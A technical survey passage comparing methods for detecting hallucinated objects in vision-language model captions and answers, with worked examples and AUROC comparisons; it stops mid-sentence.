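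LURE also replaces objects near the end of a description, because hallucinations were more common there. Chen, Yang and colleagues report the same tendency in every VLM they tested, so a score can look informative just because it rises towards the end of a caption. Zhou and colleagues also analyse a third factor, co-occurrence, and found that captions with invented objects tended to mention things that often appear together. This weakens the case for using uncertainty as a warning sign, because such associations also produce confident errors like the invented bowl.

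### Doubt about the wording

Suppose that after "Behind the table stands a", the model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "sofa", 0.45 to "couch", 0.03 to "bed" and 0.02 to "large". The entropy is 0.89, almost the same as for the blurry animal, and the NLL of "sofa" is 0.69, higher than the 0.51 for "cat". But "sofa" and "couch" name the same piece of furniture and together have 95% of the probability, so most of the uncertainty is about which word to use.

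Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubt that token probabilities mix together. A model may be unsure which claim to make next, which words to use for it, or what is true, and only the last matters for fact-checking. Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) filters out the other two. For each word, a program takes the most likely alternatives and puts each in the word's place. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the alternative counts as the same claim. If they contradict each other, it counts as a rival answer to the same question. If neither holds, the program treats it as the start of some other claim and ignores it. The score is

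CCP = Σ p(same meaning) / [Σ p(same meaning) + Σ p(contradiction)]

Here "couch" entails "sofa", "bed" contradicts it, and "large" does neither. The CCP of "sofa" is 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.97. For the blurry animal it is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, so the uncertainties now differ, at 0.03 and 0.40. A whole claim's score is 1 minus the product of its words' CCPs. Function words such as "of" have a CCP of 1, which reduces the penalty on long claims.

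CCP clearly outperformed the simpler scores on biographies written by seven text-only models, which together covered four languages. In one example, about the singer Madonna, CCP flagged an incorrect number of awards, while the plain product of probabilities flagged a true claim.

The advantage largely disappears when a VLM answers questions about images. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) tested CCP on seven open-weight models and four sets of questions. CCP beat token entropy on one set and lost on three, all by small margins, and took 3.35 seconds per question instead of 1.01. Answers to such questions are usually short and leave less room for uncertainty about wording, so captions would be a fairer test.

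### Confidence that doesn't come from the image

CCP can't detect the invented bowl in the kitchen caption. Suppose the model gives "bowl" a probability of 0.92 because kitchen tables so often have one. The NLL is then 0.08, lower than for "cat" or "sofa" above, and no rival meaning has enough probability to lower the CCP.

The model can, however, process the same text a second time without the image. If the word stays just as likely, the image contributed nothing to it. The usual measure is a log ratio:

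log p(token | image, text) − log p(token | no image, text)

Suppose "cat" in the kitchen caption has a probability of 0.80 with the photo and 0.02 without it. Its log ratio is ln(0.80 / 0.02) = 3.7. If "bowl" has a probability of 0.92 with the photo and 0.90 without it, its log ratio is only 0.02. "Bowl" looked safer than "cat" by probability alone, but the log ratio reverses that order.

A low ratio shows that evidence is missing, but the word may still be correct. If there were a bowl on the table, the model might produce the same two numbers, since it would have guessed the bowl anyway. A high ratio doesn't prove that a word is correct. A model that mistakes a pan for a bowl because of its shape could give "bowl" 0.80 with the photo and 0.02 without it, and the mistake would look as well supported as the cat. The comparison targets guesses made from habit and can miss errors of perception,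 which were the main cause of failure in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

Ratios tend to shrink as a caption goes on, for both true and false words, because the second run still includes the words the model has already written, and those words contain some of what the image showed. After "a cat licking its front", for example, the word "paw" is likely with or without the photo.

It is hard to tell how many hallucinations come from language habits. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* reports that about 95% of hallucinations lie within three tokens of a token that doesn't depend on the image, while only about half lie that close to a token whose probability the image raises. It concludes that the language side causes most of these errors. But tokens that don't depend on the image may be so common that most correct words lie close to one too.

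### VAUQ: hiding the part of the image that matters

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, compare entropies instead of probabilities, and hide only part of the image. Their method scores a whole answer in four steps:

1. The VLM answers the question, and a program averages the token entropies to get H(full).
2. The program adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each image patch, mostly in the middle layers of the network, and selects the patches with the most. Depending on the model and the dataset, this is between 20% and 80% of them.
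3. The VLM processes the same answer again with those patches blocked, which gives H(masked).
4. The score is H(full) − α × [H(masked) − H(full)], where α is a weight.

Suppose a correct answer has an entropy of 0.5, which rises to 1.5 when the key patches are removed. With α = 0.6, its score is 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.1. An answer given from habit might have an entropy of 0.3 that rises only to 0.35, for a score of 0.27. Judged by entropy alone, the habitual answer would have seemed more reliable.

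The experiments covered two LLaVA-1.5 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B on four sets of questions, with eight other scores for comparison, including semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty. VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations. Its typical lead over the best rival was only about 0.02, though on one dataset, ViLP, it led by 0.13 with the smaller LLaVA model. ViLP pairs each question with a factual image, which matches common knowledge, and counterfactual ones, which contradict it. Splitting the results by type of image shows where the gain comes from:

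| Score (AUROC) | LLaVA, factual | Qwen, factual | LLaVA, counterfactual | Qwen, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.445 |
| Change in entropy when masked | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| VAUQ (both combined) | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.601 |

On factual images, VAUQ does not improve on plain entropy. On counterfactual images, entropy is worse than guessing, because the models are more confident when they follow common knowledge and get the answer wrong. Masking helps a great deal on these images, and works better alone than combined with entropy. The large gain on ViLP is therefore better evidence of a benefit on deliberately misleading images than on ordinary photos, which are mostly factual.

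Hiding some patches matters more than which ones are hidden. On VisualCoT, a dataset that marks the part of each image needed for the answer, hiding the patches with the most attention gave AUROCs 0.011 to 0.026 higher than using a blank image. Hiding the marked region instead added at most about another 0.01. Park and colleagues also show a failure case in which an image has several prominent objects and the attention misses some of the relevant ones.

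Entropy differences can miss an image's effect on an answer that probability ratios would detect. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a photo of a blue orange and a question about its colour. Suppose a model would answer "orange" with 95% probability without the photo and correctly answers "blue" with 95% probability with it. The photo changes the answer, but the entropy is equally low both times, so the difference is zero. The log ratio for "blue" would be large. However, the good results on counterfactual images suggest that masking usually leaves models less certain.

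VAUQ requires no training, but choosing α and the share of hidden patches requires a set of labelled answers. The best α ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. Settings chosen on one dataset can work on another. For example, LLaVA's AUROC on the perception benchmark CVBench fell only from 0.732 to 0.723 with settings from a different benchmark.

### VIG-TUQ: weighting words by their dependence on the image

Hoche and colleagues use the comparison for a different purpose. Their method, VIG-TUQ, treats dependence on the image as a measure of how much a token's entropy should count, and leaves the entropy as the only sign of uncertainty. A program runs the answer with and without the image and measures how far the two next-token distributions differ at each step, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

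JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

This is the formula for epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of two, in which one member sees the image and the other doesn't. The program divides each token's divergence by the total for the answer to get a share Jₜ. It does the same with the attention each token pays to the image in one chosen layer, which gives Aₜ. The score is then

Σₜ (a × Jₜ + b × Aₜ) × Hₜ

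with weights a and b. Consider the answer "a red bus", with token entropies of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.50, mostly because of "a". If the tokens' shares of image dependence are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, the weighted average is 0.33, and most of it now comes from "red".

VIG-TUQ's weighting reduces the effect of uncertainty about words that have little to do with the picture. It does not help detect the invented bowl, and may make it harder to detect, since "bowl" has low entropy and would also get a low weight. A word that depends little on the image is suspect under the log ratio but has almost no effect on the VIG-TUQ score.

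The tests used the same seven models and four question sets as the tests of CCP, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the models. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, VizWiz uses photos taken by blind people, VQA-RAD uses medical scans, and AdVQA has questions designed to make models answer incorrectly.

| Score | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds |
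|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| CCP | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.631 | 3.35 |
| Weighted by divergence only | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 1.32 |
| Weighted by attention only | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 1.21 |
| VIG-TUQ (both weights) | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.656 | 0.646 | 5.68 |

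VIG-TUQ beats plain entropy by 0.02 to 0.04, and almost all of that gain comes from the attention weights. The comparison with and without the image barely helps on OK-VQA, helps a little on VizWiz and does slightly worse than plain entropy on the other two datasets. For Idefics-9B, tuning set the comparison's weight to zero on all four datasets. Some combinations of model and dataset gain almost nothing. For example, Qwen3.5-2B, the newest model tested, went from 0.651 to 0.652 on OK-VQA. On AdVQA, the simple probability of Idefics-9B's answer scored 0.665, compared with 0.617 for VIG-TUQ.

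Part of the improvement also depends on tuning the weights and the layer for each dataset. With one setting per model, the average gain over entropy is 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 is modest, and kernel language entropy does better on three of the four datasets but takes about four times the computing time.

VAUQ and VIG-TUQ both compute numbers for individual tokens as an intermediate step, but they have been tested only on judging whether a whole answer is correct, so neither has been shown to find the wrong part of an answer.

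### Cutting a caption where the evidence runs out

Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, apply the log ratio to parts of a caption. For a claim with n tokens, the evidence is the average ratio

E = (1/n) Σⱼ [log p(tⱼ | image, text) − log p(tⱼ | blank, text)]

where the blank is an input of zeros. In captions, a "claim" here means a whole sentence, so the kitchen caption would be a single claim, and a well-supported cat could make up for an invented bowl.

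The system, EGVCA, has the VLM write a caption as usual, then splits it into sentences. It always keeps the first sentence and checks the others in order. When a sentence's evidence falls below a threshold (0.25 for LLaVA-1.5-7B), EGVCA deletes that sentence and everything after it. This avoids keeping sentences that refer back to a deleted one, but it also discards any later sentences that were correct.

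In tests on three sets of 500 COCO photos, the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 21.9% to 10.9%. It also fell for two other VLMs, from 20.3% to 12.7% for MiniGPT-4 and from 21.5% to 12.6% for mPLUG-Owl2. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell much less, from 7.1% to 5.8% for LLaVA.

EGVCA also cut the captions to about half their length. It stopped 92% of LLaVA's captions early and kept an average of 1.46 sentences out of 3.33. Any method that shortens captions will appear to reduce hallucination, because later sentences contain more errors. The hallucinated share of object mentions rose from 4.1% in first sentences to 6.8% in second, 9.7% in third and 17.9% from the fourth on.

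A rough calculation suggests that shorter captions may explain the whole effect. Suppose a program kept every first sentence and added the second in a random 46% of captions. If first and second sentences mention equally many objects, about 5.0% of the remaining mentions would be hallucinated, and at most 11.5% of captions would contain a hallucination. EGVCA's figures are 5.8% and 10.9%. Han and colleagues also report better scores for caption quality, but these compare the output with COCO's single-sentence human captions, so they favor shorter captions too.

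Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of length. The POPE benchmark asks whether a particular object is in a photo. EGVCA adjusts the model's answer by combining the log ratio for the object's name with the change that the image makes to the model's preference for "yes" over "no". LLaVA's F1 rose from 0.857 to 0.901 when the absent objects in the questions were random. In POPE's adversarial version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the photo, like a bowl on a kitchen table. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.0% on this version, while MiniGPT-4's was practically unchanged and mPLUG-Owl2's rose by 1.5 points. The method is meant to correct this kind of error, so these mixed results outweigh the gains on random objects.

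The result also depends on which picture is used to represent "no image". With a black picture, 5.6% of the object mentions left in LLaVA's captions were hallucinated. With another photo, chosen at random, 6.6% were, perhaps because that photo's own content made some words unlikely.

### What the scores need from the model

Token NLL and entropy come free with the answer, provided the program can read the probabilities. The other methods need more.

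| Score | Extra work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | None | Probability of each written token |
| Entropy | None | Probabilities of all possible tokens |
| Ensemble | One run per additional model | Several trained models |
| CCP | Search for alternative words; a language inference model | Most likely alternatives at each step |
| VAUQ | One pass with patches hidden | All probabilities, attention, and a way to block patches |
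| VIG-TUQ | One pass without the image | All probabilities and attention |
| EGVCA (captions) | Two scoring passes, with and without the image | Probability of a given text |

The extra passes are relatively fast because the model processes a finished text all at once instead of writing it token by token. On ViLP, VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per question with LLaVA, compared with 7.05 seconds for semantic entropy. EGVCA took about one and a half times as long as writing the caption.

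Access to token probabilities is the bigger obstacle. All the image experiments described here used open-weight or purpose-trained models, and some of the strongest commercial models no longer return these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they can't return token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but their users must choose between reasoning and probabilities.

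Even where an interface supports returning output probabilities, the feature may not work reliably. In the developer forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted the probabilities as a confidence signal received an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format. A tester in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini. According to a forum reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the OpenAI-compatible interface for Google's Gemini did not yet support the probabilities. This does not show what Google's own interface returns.

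A list of 20 tokens is enough for NLL and usually for a fair estimate of entropy, but not for EGVCA's log ratio, which requires the probability of a fixed text given a blank image. An interface that reports probabilities only for the tokens it has just generated can't provide this, because the model may write different text when given the blank image. A developer could instead have an open-weight VLM score the commercial model's text, but the probabilities would then reflect how the second model would have worded it. LLaVA's scores had the same weakness on captions it had not written.

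## Scoring objects from attention and image representations

With an open-weight VLM, a detector can use attention weights and the vectors for each image patch and word, as well as the output probabilities. Several methods use these weights and vectors to compute a grounding score, which measures how strongly the image supports an object word. Such a score could catch the invented bowl in the kitchen caption because no patch shows a bowl, even though the model may give the word a high probability.

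### Attention to the image and to earlier words

The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads with their own weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads. When the model writes a word, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the image patches, the user's request and the words so far. The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) adds up the part that goes to the image:

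SVAR = (1/H) Σ(layers) Σ(heads) Σ(patches) A

Here A is the attention weight from the object word to a patch, H is the number of heads in a layer, and the first sum covers only the middle layers. If the heads give the image an average weight of 0.30 for "cat" and 0.10 for "bowl", then "bowl" has the lower SVAR, which suggests it is more likely to be hallucinated.

The prelim attention score (PAS) adds up the attention weights on the words the model has already written, so a high value suggests hallucination. The two scores tend to move in opposite directions, because more weight on earlier words leaves less for the image. Both can also change with a word's position alone, since the hundredth word of a caption has many more earlier words to attend to than the tenth.

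Some patches, known as attention sinks, attract a lot of weight whatever word the model is writing, so a large total doesn't guarantee that the attention falls on anything useful.

### Evidence in individual patches

Internal Confidence checks whether any patch "reads" as the object. It uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output layer to a vector from inside the network, as though that vector were about to produce a word. For a patch on the cat's face, the most likely word might be "cat". The score is the highest probability that any patch i gives the object word in any layer l:

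Internal Confidence = max over i and l of softmax(W hₗ(i))[object]

where hₗ(i) is the patch's vector and W is the matrix of the output layer.

Contextual Lens compares the patch with the word's own vector instead. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

Contextual Lens = max over i of cos(h(i), h(object))

The vector of a word reflects the sentence around it, so "bat" has different vectors in a baseball scene and in a cave.

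Both scores depend on the single best patch, so one misleading patch is enough to make an absent object look real. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, average over several patches and add a comparison with the scene as a whole. Their score, GLSim, takes four steps:

1. The logit lens selects the K patches that give the object word the highest probability.
2. The local score is the average cosine similarity between those patches and the object word.
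3. The global score is the cosine similarity between the object word and the last token of the user's request. That token comes after the image, so its vector contains a summary of both.
4. The final score is w × global + (1 − w) × local, with w around 0.6.

For LLaVA, K = 32, about 6% of its 576 patches, worked best. Two examples illustrate why Park and Li combine the scores. A model mentioned a dining table at a birthday party that had none. The global score was high because a table suited the scene, but the local score was low. Another model reported a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle. The leather seat looked enough like a handbag to raise the local score, but the global score was low because a handbag didn't suit the scene.

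Park and Li compared all of these scores except PAS on 5,000 photos from COCO and 5,000 from Objects365, a dataset with 365 object categories. In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on newer models. The table gives AUROCs from Park and Li for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from Wu and colleagues for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | LLaVA-1.5, Objects365 | Qwen2.5-VL, COCO | Qwen2.5-VL, Objects365 | OneVision, COCO | OneVision, Objects365 |
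|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Token entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| SVAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GLSim | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

On LLaVA-1.5, GLSim is well ahead on COCO, and nearly every grounding score beats the output probabilities. On the newer models, GLSim's lead over SVAR shrinks to 0.02 on COCO, and SVAR does better on Objects365. GLSim's settings may be part of the reason, since Park and Li found that the best layers and K differed even between LLaVA and Shikra, another older VLM. SVAR is simpler and held up better on the newer models, so it seems the safer first choice for a new model.

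The AUPRC figures in these comparisons are much higher, but they treat real objects as the positive class. Since most mentions are real, even a weak score gets a high AUPRC. For example, NLL has an AUPRC of 0.85 on COCO with LLaVA-1.5, but an AUROC of only 0.64.

Park and Li also tested the parts of GLSim separately on LLaVA. The global score alone reached 0.793, the local score alone 0.788, and the two combined 0.837. When they chose the patches by attention instead of by the logit lens, the local score fell to 0.663, which suggests that the patches with the most attention often don't show the object.

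The global score is strong, but it measures how well an object suits the scene, so it may favour an invented object that is plausible there, such as a bowl of fruit on a kitchen table. GLSim gives this score more than half the weight (w = 0.6).

### How widely the attention spreads

SVAR gives the same score to attention on one object and attention scattered over the whole photo if the totals match. An entropy over patches would distinguish them, but it makes large objects look uncertain. Suppose the kitchen table covers 288 of 576 patches and the model divides its attention evenly among them while writing "table". The entropy is ln 288 = 5.66, or 89% of the maximum. If the model instead divides its attention evenly among the six patches of a small cat while writing "cat", the entropy is ln 6 = 1.79, or 28% of the maximum, even though all the attention is on the right object in both cases.

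*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* removes this effect by adding up the attention within each type of object before it computes the entropy. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "table" or "wall", provides the groups. If p(c) is the share of the image attention that goes to class c, and the image contains |C| classes, then

SAE = −(1 / log |C|) Σ p(c) log p(c)

The table and the cat now both score 0. If 40% of the image attention for "bowl" falls on the table, 30% on the cat and 30% on the chairs, and the wall is the only other class, its SAE is 0.79. The detector then multiplies 1 − SAE by the total attention on the image, so a word counts as reliable only if its attention to the image is both strong and concentrated. It averages the result over the heads in the middle 40% of layers.

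The gain over total attention is small. On 1,000 COCO photos, the method's AUROC was 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.749 and 0.747 for the strongest of six baselines, which uses the share of attention on the image. AUPRC rose by only 0.002 on both models. The method requires no training, but it needs the separate segmentation model.

The segments needn't be exact. The same paper uses SAE to adjust attention while the model writes, which cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.9% to 24.2%. Moving a fifth of the patches to the wrong segment raised that share only to 27.3%. However, the adjustment also reduced the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 78% to 68%.

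Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, measure spread without a segmentation model and combine it with a similarity score. Their attention dispersion score keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention, joins neighbouring ones into blobs and discards very small blobs as likely attention sinks. If m is the attention in the remaining blobs and Ĥ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

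dispersion = (1 − m) × Ĥ

Large objects can still look uncertain on this measure. In the table example, the top 10% is about 58 patches, which hold only 20% of the attention. The other 230 table patches count as background, and the dispersion is about 0.68. The cat's patches all fit within the top 10%, so its dispersion is 0.

The second score, grounding consistency, is the average cosine similarity between the object word and its most similar patches. This is close to GLSim's local score, except that it selects the patches by similarity. Nguyen and colleagues compute both scores in every layer and train a classifier on them. They used 4,000 COCO photos, reserved 10% of them for testing, and had GPT-4o label the objects.

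The AUROC was 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. The strongest baseline, based on the same work as Internal Confidence, reached 0.85, 0.89 and 0.89, respectively. The size of the gain on LLaVA is unclear because the paper reports 0.92 elsewhere for the same two features.

Much of this performance comes from training on many layers. For LLaVA, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72 with dispersion scores from a single band of layers, and 0.86 with scores from all layers. The classifier can learn a pattern across layers that would be lost in a single number.

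### Detectors that learn from labelled mistakes

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, go further and include facts about the caption itself. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption and to appear only once, so a word's position and the number of repetitions help to predict errors. But a classifier could rely on these easy clues and learn little from the model's internal signals. HaloProbe therefore trains two networks:

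- The main network receives 4,102 numbers, nearly all of them describing the strength and spread of attention in individual heads. It trains on data balanced so that position and repetition no longer predict the label. Its output is f.
- A smaller network estimates from position and repetition alone how likely a word is to be correct, using the natural mix of right and wrong words. Its output is g.

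Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(correct) = f × g / [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals for "bowl" give f = 0.3. The same signals can lead to opposite verdicts depending on where the word appears in the caption. The result is 0.89 early on, where g might be 0.95, but 0.39 later, with g = 0.6.

Zohrabi and colleagues trained HaloProbe on half of 5,000 COCO photos. Its AUROC was 0.935 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.936 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.918 for Shikra. The strongest baseline for LLaVA, a small network trained on sums of attention, scored 0.902. They took that figure from an earlier paper that used different COCO photos, so the gap of 0.03 is weak evidence that HaloProbe is better.

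Testing the detector on the same data with parts removed is more informative. Without attention, AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.828. Without the output probabilities it fell only to 0.929, and without the caption features to 0.921. The caption features alone reached 0.817, so a detector can do fairly well without any information about what is in the photo.

The paper's 92.5% precision and 95.8% recall for LLaVA measure how well HaloProbe identifies correct objects. Together with the 90% accuracy, they imply that it catches about 60% of hallucinated mentions and that nearly three quarters of the mentions it flags are hallucinated. The flags are still useful. When GPT-5 removed the flagged objects from captions, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL. F1, which measures the balance between real and invented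 objects, barely changed for either model, which suggests that the editing removed few real objects.

HaloProbe is much weaker on unusual cases. When Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on hallucinations near the start of captions and correct objects near the end, its accuracy averaged 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier. The Bayesian step helps, but HaloProbe could still easily miss a hallucinated bowl in the first sentence.

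Wu and colleagues train the VLM itself to produce a warning. They found that a linear classifier could separate real from hallucinated objects using the vectors in the last layer, although NLL separated them poorly. They conclude that the output layer fails to pass on information the network already has. They also cite the weak alignment between the output layer and the direction separating the two groups, with a ratio between 0.015 and 0.024. But a random direction in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would give about 0.016, so this ratio doesn't show an unusual mismatch. The comparison with NLL is better evidence, though the linear classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples, which NLL doesn't use.

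Their method, TruthLens, uses a special token that the model almost never writes, such as an image placeholder. The score of an object word is

S = log p(special token | image, request, earlier words) + 28

Training pushes S towards 10 for real objects and 0 for hallucinated ones. These values correspond to token probabilities of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻¹³. The program can tell them apart, but both are far too low for the token to appear in the caption. A penalty keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on 13 general benchmarks hardly changed.

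The program reads the score just before the model writes the object word, so the score, like token entropy, doesn't depend on which word the program picks. TruthLens therefore estimates whether the model is about to make an error, and this estimate is less useful when the program randomly draws an unlikely word.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 4,000 COCO photos with eight captions per photo, which took 6 to 12 hours on four data-centre GPUs. On new COCO photos, TruthLens reached an AUROC of 0.91 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.93 for LLaVA-OneVision. GLSim, the strongest baseline, reached 0.84, 0.74 and 0.77. On Objects365, which it was not trained on, TruthLens reached 0.78, 0.72 and 0.82, which was 0.05 to 0.10 above the best baseline for each model.

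None of those baselines was trained on labels, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of labelled data than for that of the special token. A plain classifier trained on the same last-layer vectors would be a fairer baseline. The Objects365 results do show that the benefit extends beyond COCO's 80 categories.

### Conflicting evidence and unstable patches

Two further methods detect uncertainty before it reaches the output probabilities. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the last layer scores candidate words. For each word, the layer adds up positive and negative contributions from thousands of features. The word's probability depends only on the totals, so it is the same whether a total of 2 comes from weak evidence for the word or from strong evidence both for and against it.

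Huang and colleagues measure the difference with Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows a source to leave part of its belief uncommitted. In a simplified case with one candidate word, let w⁺ be the total weight of evidence for the word and w⁻ the total against it:

conflict = (1 − e^(−w⁺)) × (1 − e^(−w⁻))

Weights of 2.2 for and 0.2 against give a net total of 2 and a conflict of 0.16. Weights of 5 for and 3 against give the same net total, but a conflict of 0.94. The full method combines the evidence on every word in the vocabulary. An answer's score is the highest conflict at any of its tokens.

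"Detecting Multimodal Hallucinations with Fine-Grained Uncertainty Estimates" tests its method on PRE-HAL, a set of multiple-choice questions about objects, scenes and relations. The AUROC was 0.59 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.67 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 0.58 for mPLUG-Owl3. The best baseline that needed only one answer was the answer's length, at 0.55, 0.57 and 0.51. Measuring how often repeated answers agreed gave 0.65, 0.66 and 0.68, which beats the method on two of the three models but requires several runs.

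The method requires no training and did best on questions about scenes, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.71. Most of the other results are too low for practical use. The calculation gives each token a conflict value, but the test covers only whole answers, so it provides no evidence that the token with the highest value is the wrong one.

*On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* (2025) looks for uncertainty in the image encoder, before the language model receives anything. It adds a very small disturbance to the image, chosen to upset the encoder as much as possible, and measures how far each patch's vector moves in the early layers:

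uncertainty of patch i = ‖v(i, disturbed image) − v(i, original image)‖

A patch that moves a long way has an unstable representation, which the paper treats as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The paper reports that these patches are associated with hallucinations, and that blocking them in the encoder's middle layers reduced hallucinations without retraining the model.

This method aims to prevent errors, so it has no AUROC to compare with the detectors' AUROCs. It also scores patches, and the invented bowl has no patch of its own. To flag the word "bowl", a detector would have to connect the word to certain patches, for example through attention, which would bring back the weaknesses of attention.

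### Uncertainty, weak grounding and learned error patterns

Most of these scores don't measure uncertainty in the usual sense. They fall into three groups, and a warning means something different in each.

In the first group, a high score means that something is spread out or in conflict. Attention entropy belongs here, but it measures uncertainty only by analogy with the entropy of a prediction. An attention weight of 0.4 on the table isn't a 40% probability of anything. The spread can also be appropriate, since the evidence for the word "kitchen" may lie in the stove, the sink and the table together. There is still some connection with ordinary uncertainty, as *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that token entropy tends to rise when attention heads focus on different places. Evidential conflict and unstable patches are closer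 to ordinary uncertainty, because they concern the evidence for a prediction or how much the model's representation of the image varies.

SVAR, Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim measure grounding, so a low value indicates that a word has little support in the image, however confident the model is. A high PAS value is an indirect sign of the same problem. But a correct word can also appear poorly grounded. For example, when a caption mentions a cat a second time, the model may rely on the first mention instead of attending to the image again.

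HaloProbe, TruthLens and the combined detector of Nguyen and colleagues learn to predict errors. A high predicted risk means that a word resembles those labelled wrong in the training data. The resemblance may involve weak grounding, uncertainty, the word's position or something else that predicts the label. If the labelling script counts the "orange" in "orange wall" as a hallucinated fruit, the detector can learn to repeat the mistake. A trained detector can be the most accurate option on data similar to its training data and still give little indication of why a word is suspect.

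Like the log ratio, grounding scores can miss errors of perception. If a model mistakes a pan for a bowl, its attention may be concentrated on the pan, and the patches there may closely resemble its representation of a bowl. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a test that separates this kind of error from one in which the model mentions a bowl because of the context. After a hallucinated object is detected, the test hides the patches with the most attention and has the model write the caption again. The paper attributes the error to visual uncertainty if the object disappears from the new caption, and to the context if it remains. The test is useful for diagnosis, but an object's disappearance can't serve as a warning by itself, because a real object may also disappear from the caption when its patches are hidden.

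### Access, and errors beyond objects

All these methods need access to the model's internals, so in practice they require open weights. TruthLens comes closest to an exception because, after fine-tuning, it needs only the probability of one output token. But that probability is so small that the token would never appear in a list of the 20 most likely tokens.

The evidence on errors other than invented objects is limited. Wu and colleagues tested the scores on CLEVR, a set of questions about the colours, materials and positions of computer-drawn shapes. With Qwen2.5-VL, NLL reached an AUROC of 0.89, ahead of GLSim at 0.80 and SVAR at 0.74. Internal Confidence scored 0.33, far worse than guessing. TruthLens reached 0.92 after separate training on CLEVR. The model answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, so these figures are based on only about 115 errors. On SpatialMQA, a harder set of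 questions about relative positions, the best grounding score reached 0.65, compared with 0.60 for NLL and 0.76 for TruthLens, which was again trained separately.

Grounding scores probably work poorly here because they check words one at a time. If a picture contains a red cube and a blue ball, some patches support "blue" and others support "cube", so "a blue cube" can look well grounded. Numbers are even harder to check, since no single patch shows that there are two chairs instead of three.

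Zohrabi and colleagues adapted HaloProbe to yes-or-no questions from AMBER by letting the detector overrule LLaVA-1.5's answers. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.1% on attributes and from 67.4% to 81.2% on relations. The detector also receives LLaVA's answer, which may explain some of the gain. LLaVA found only 55% of the true relations, so a detector could improve the results considerably just by learning that LLaVA's "no" is often wrong.

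## Scoring claims by re-asking and resampling

Users of closed models can't compute grounding scores and often can't get token probabilities, but they can still test a model's claims by sending it the image again with new questions. A program splits the answer into claims, turns each claim into a question, collects several answers to each question from the same model and measures how well they agree.

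### Ten answers per claim

For the kitchen caption, the program might ask "Is there a cat on the table?", "Is the table wooden?", "Are there two chairs?" and "Is there a bowl of fruit on the table?" Suppose it collects ten answers to each. All ten confirm the cat, the table and the chairs, but only six confirm the bowl. The entropies of the two kinds of result are

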